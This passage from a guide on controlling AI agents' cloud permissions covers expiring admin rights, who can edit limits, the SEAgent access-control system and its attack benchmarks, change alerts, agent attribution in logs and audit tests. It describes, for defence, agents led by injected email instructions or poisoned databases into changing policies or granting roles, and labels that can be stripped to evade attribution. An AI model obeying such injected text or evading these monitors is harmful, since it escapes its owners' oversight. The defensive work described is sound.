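One limit is to give administrators modification rights only when they need and request them. These rights expire automatically, after at most eight hours in Microsoft's system. For agents, AWS recommends that sessions last 15 to 60 minutes and that any extra permissions end when the operation does.

If an administrator had her rights only when she needed them, and she needed them for two hours a week, she would have them about 1% of the time. Someone who steals her account could still request them, so the request should need another person's approval. She also remains an indirect modifier when she doesn't have the rights, because she can request them.

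Time-limited administrator rights cause delay in an emergency. Any account that the administrator added to a policy also keeps its access after those rights expire, which companies usually overlook. The company therefore needs to compare policies, owners and credentials before and after each session.

### Who can change the limits

Each of these limits is a setting that somebody can change. In AWS's example of automated checks, the reference policy is a file in a storage bucket, so anyone who can write to that bucket can change what the checks accept. The company could protect the bucket with another policy, but somebody could edit that policy too.

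Another layer only moves the problem, so the company has to choose a last group of people and trust them. This group should be:

- **Small**, because each member is a way to change every agent under the limits.
- **Named**, with an individual account for each member. If they share an account, the log can't show who used it.
- **Separate** from the people who build, use or instruct the agents. If a member runs a coding agent under her administrator account, that agent has joined the group.

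AWS recommends that developers maintain their applications' roles while a central team maintains the permissions boundaries. The denials in the coding agent's policy restrict only that agent, so another administrator in the account could still edit the boundary. A service control policy can prevent everyone in the account except the central team from editing it.

The group that can change an agent's permissions can also be too small. If the shop's group has only two members and both are away, nobody can correct a faulty limit. An emergency account with a sealed password would solve this, as long as any use of it immediately alerts someone outside the group.

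### Mandatory access control

Under *mandatory access control*, unlike discretionary access control, a central policy applies to everyone, and neither owners nor programs can change it. The boundary pattern is a partial example because the agent can't change the cap on its own access.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this idea to agents' tools. Their system, SEAgent, works in four steps:

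1. Before the agent runs, a developer labels each tool, agent and database. The labels show, for example, whether a tool's output is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are.
2. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a set of rules. One rule forbids any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that makes a sensitive change.
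4. If a rule matches, SEAgent follows it by blocking the call, asking the user or allowing it. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

Suppose the shop's help-desk agent reads an email and then tries to edit a group. SEAgent would block the edit, however persuasive the email, because the path begins with an untrusted source. It would also block a genuine request emailed by a manager. But if the clerk typed her request into the chat, none of the study's four rules would stop her from joining the refund maintainers. The shop would have to add a rule that checks the tool call for that group's name.

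Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an agent that had no defence and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other:

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo benchmark | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
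| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Legitimate tasks blocked, by number of tools | Not applicable | 5.26% to 18.31% | 0% to 5.13% |
| Average time per task, by number of tools | 10 to 16 seconds | 22 to 64 seconds | 9 to 13 seconds |

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark either, including attacks through poisoned databases, which succeeded up to 80% of the time without a defence.

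Checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. SEAgent's memory component was off in the tool-call tests above. When Ji and colleagues turned it on for tasks with one tool, the average time rose from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds and the agent used 35% more tokens. Accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74% to 50%. In longer conversations between several agents, the component reduced token use by 32% in one scenario and 39% in another, because it carried forward only the relevant history.

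The security results depend on correct labels. SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because they used Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted in practice, but since anyone can edit Wikipedia, this would also make prompt injection through it possible again. The evidence on attacks that pass from one agent to another is weaker because it comes from case studies instead of a benchmark.

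SEAgent is also less mandatory than described. When it asks the user about a call, the user can permanently allow the same pattern, and that exception takes priority over other rules. A company that wants a policy its users can't change would have to let only the people who maintain the agent's limits grant permanent exceptions. Those people, and anyone who can edit the labels, belong on the list of who can change the agent's access.

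AWS announced a related product, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026, and it is still in preview. It converts a company's written rules into fixed ones and uses mathematical proofs to check that agents will stay within them. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that a consistently enforced rule can still be wrong. A reviewer would also need to know who can edit the rules.

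### Changes that should trigger an alert

Limits fail, and some people need the power to change access, so the company also has to watch for changes:

| Change | Examples | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | PutRolePolicy, AttachRolePolicy, CreatePolicyVersion or SetDefaultPolicyVersion in AWS, UpdatePolicy in AgentCore, SetIamPolicy in Google Cloud | Whether an approved pull request contains the same change |
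| Boundaries | DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary, or an edit to the boundary itself | What the role's policies allow without the boundary |
| Trust | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | Whether the policy now names a person or another account |
| Ownership | A new owner of a blueprint or service principal in Entra | Whether the new owner has added a credential |
| Credentials | A new access key, blueprint secret or service account key | Whether the old credential still works |
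| Groups | A new member of a group that can change an agent | Whether an agent added the member, and at whose request |
| Bypass lists | A GitHub ruleset that someone has edited or disabled | What anyone merged before the rules changed back |
| Logs | A change to logging or to the alerts themselves | What happened while the records were incomplete |

AWS customers can use two monitoring services, AWS Config and EventBridge, to raise alerts about changes to an agent's access within minutes. Deployment roles make many legitimate changes, so staff may start ignoring alerts about them. The company can reduce the number of alerts by raising one only when a change doesn't match an approved pull request. The alerts should go to someone who can't make these changes. Otherwise, the person who made a change could be the only one to see the alert about it.

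Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes an alert called "Sensitive Role Granted by AI Agent", which appears when an agent gives someone a role that Google considers sensitive. Its severity is Medium or High, depending on the role. In Google's example, an agent makes a person an administrator of stored secrets, and the alert lists the agent, the role and the person.

Google tells staff to look for SetIamPolicy in the logs and contact the owner of the agent's project. If the agent used a service account, staff can delete the account and replace its keys, though other programs that depend on the account will lose access. They should also consider deleting the agent and anything unfamiliar that it created.

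The steps don't include revoking the role the agent granted. Staff should do this too, because deleting the agent in Google's example would leave the person with access to the secrets. They also shouldn't rely on this finding alone, because it responds to role grants and may not appear if an agent adds someone to a group that already has the role.

### Recording the agent and the person

When an agent changes a policy, the log should record both the agent and the person it acted for. The shop can't tell which of its 300 employees made the request if the log lists only the help-desk agent, or whether an employee made the change herself or through an agent if it lists only the employee.

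A company can create the second problem by letting agents take on users' roles. AWS warns that this blurs the audit trail and gives the agent all the user's permissions for the session. It recommends that the agent keep its own identity and pass along a signed token that identifies the user. In Microsoft's system, each request carries the person's token, the agent's identity and the context, such as the incident the agent is working on. The request must be within the limits of all three. Because the person needs an active session, agents can have trouble dealing with incidents after hours.

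Amazon's WorkSpaces for AI agents, which lets agents operate ordinary office software, also keeps the two identities separate. *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026) reports that the service takes a screenshot just before each of the agent's actions and combines the screenshots into a video with an AI-written summary. The company stores these records in its own file store. A reviewer should check who can delete them, and rely on the screenshots more than the summary.

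Coding agents on an engineer's laptop are harder to distinguish from the engineer because they often use the engineer's own credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to add the agent's name and session to AWS's CloudTrail records, using labels that agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave in the environment when they start a program. The method assumes agents don't try to hide, so it is better for explaining how a file store was deleted than for catching someone who removes the labels on purpose.

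Two agents that share a role can also look alike in the logs. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of separate identities for individual agents. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS checks the agent's environment before issuing a credential. One type of credential lasts up to an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours by default.

A log that names both the agent and the person it acted for can still mislead. If an agent working for a manager follows an instruction in an email to change a policy, the log will show that it made the change on her behalf. The company also needs a record of what the agent read before the change, or it may blame the manager for something she never requested.

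### When to repeat a review

AWS recommends checking agents' permissions every quarter. Many companies review employees' access once a year, but AWS considers this too slow for agents, whose permissions can change whenever staff add a tool or rewrite a prompt. A quarterly review is a reasonable minimum for an agent like the refund agent, but an agent that can edit policies probably needs a monthly review.

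Some changes should prompt a new review immediately:

- The agent gets a new tool, role or source of outside text.
- Someone joins or leaves the group that maintains its limits.
- A company that supplies the agent or its platform changes what a role can do.

Permissions can expand without any edit by the customer. IAMTrail's *AgentRegistryFullAccess* (2026) notes that this AWS-maintained policy allows every operation in AWS's agent registry, so anyone who has it will automatically get permission to use each operation AWS adds.

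A quarterly check for unused permissions can also flag ones that are still needed. DevToCash's agent uses a 90-day window for one of its reports, so a permission that the shop needs only for its annual accounts would look unused for most of the year. The agent watches for refused requests after each reduction and proposes restoring the old policy if something stops working.

### Testing whether a review was done properly

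A reviewer can sign off on a review without having found everyone who can change the agent's identity or permissions. An auditor can check in several ways whether the review missed anyone.

The quickest way to check an access review is to compare its list of modifiers with the logs. The auditor finds every principal that changed the agent's policies, code or credentials in the past three months. Each one should be on the list unless it lost its access before the review. A missing name proves that the review was incomplete, but a perfect match is weaker evidence that it was complete, because most people who can change an agent never do.

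An auditor can test both the limits and the alerts by **trying a forbidden change**. In a separate test account, the auditor uses a copy of the coding agent's role to try to create a role without a permissions boundary, delete an existing boundary and edit the boundary's text. AWS should refuse all three. The auditor then deletes a boundary from an administrator's account and times how long the alert takes to reach the right person.

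Removing a limit in a simulation shows what that limit alone prevents. Since July 2026, AWS's policy simulator has let users test a request as though a chosen policy didn't exist, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026). If removing one denial would let a contractor change the refund agent, the review should list that denial and everyone who can remove it.

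**Planting a known route** tests the reviewers' method. Before the next review, the auditor adds a harmless route in the test account, such as a user who can replace the code of a function that has a powerful role. If the reviewers don't report it, they would probably miss a similar route to the real agent.

The auditor should also ask what changed because of the last review. Each name on the list needs a dated decision to keep or remove its access, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. To check a few removals, the auditor can sign in with a test account that has the same permissions and confirm that the old route no longer works.
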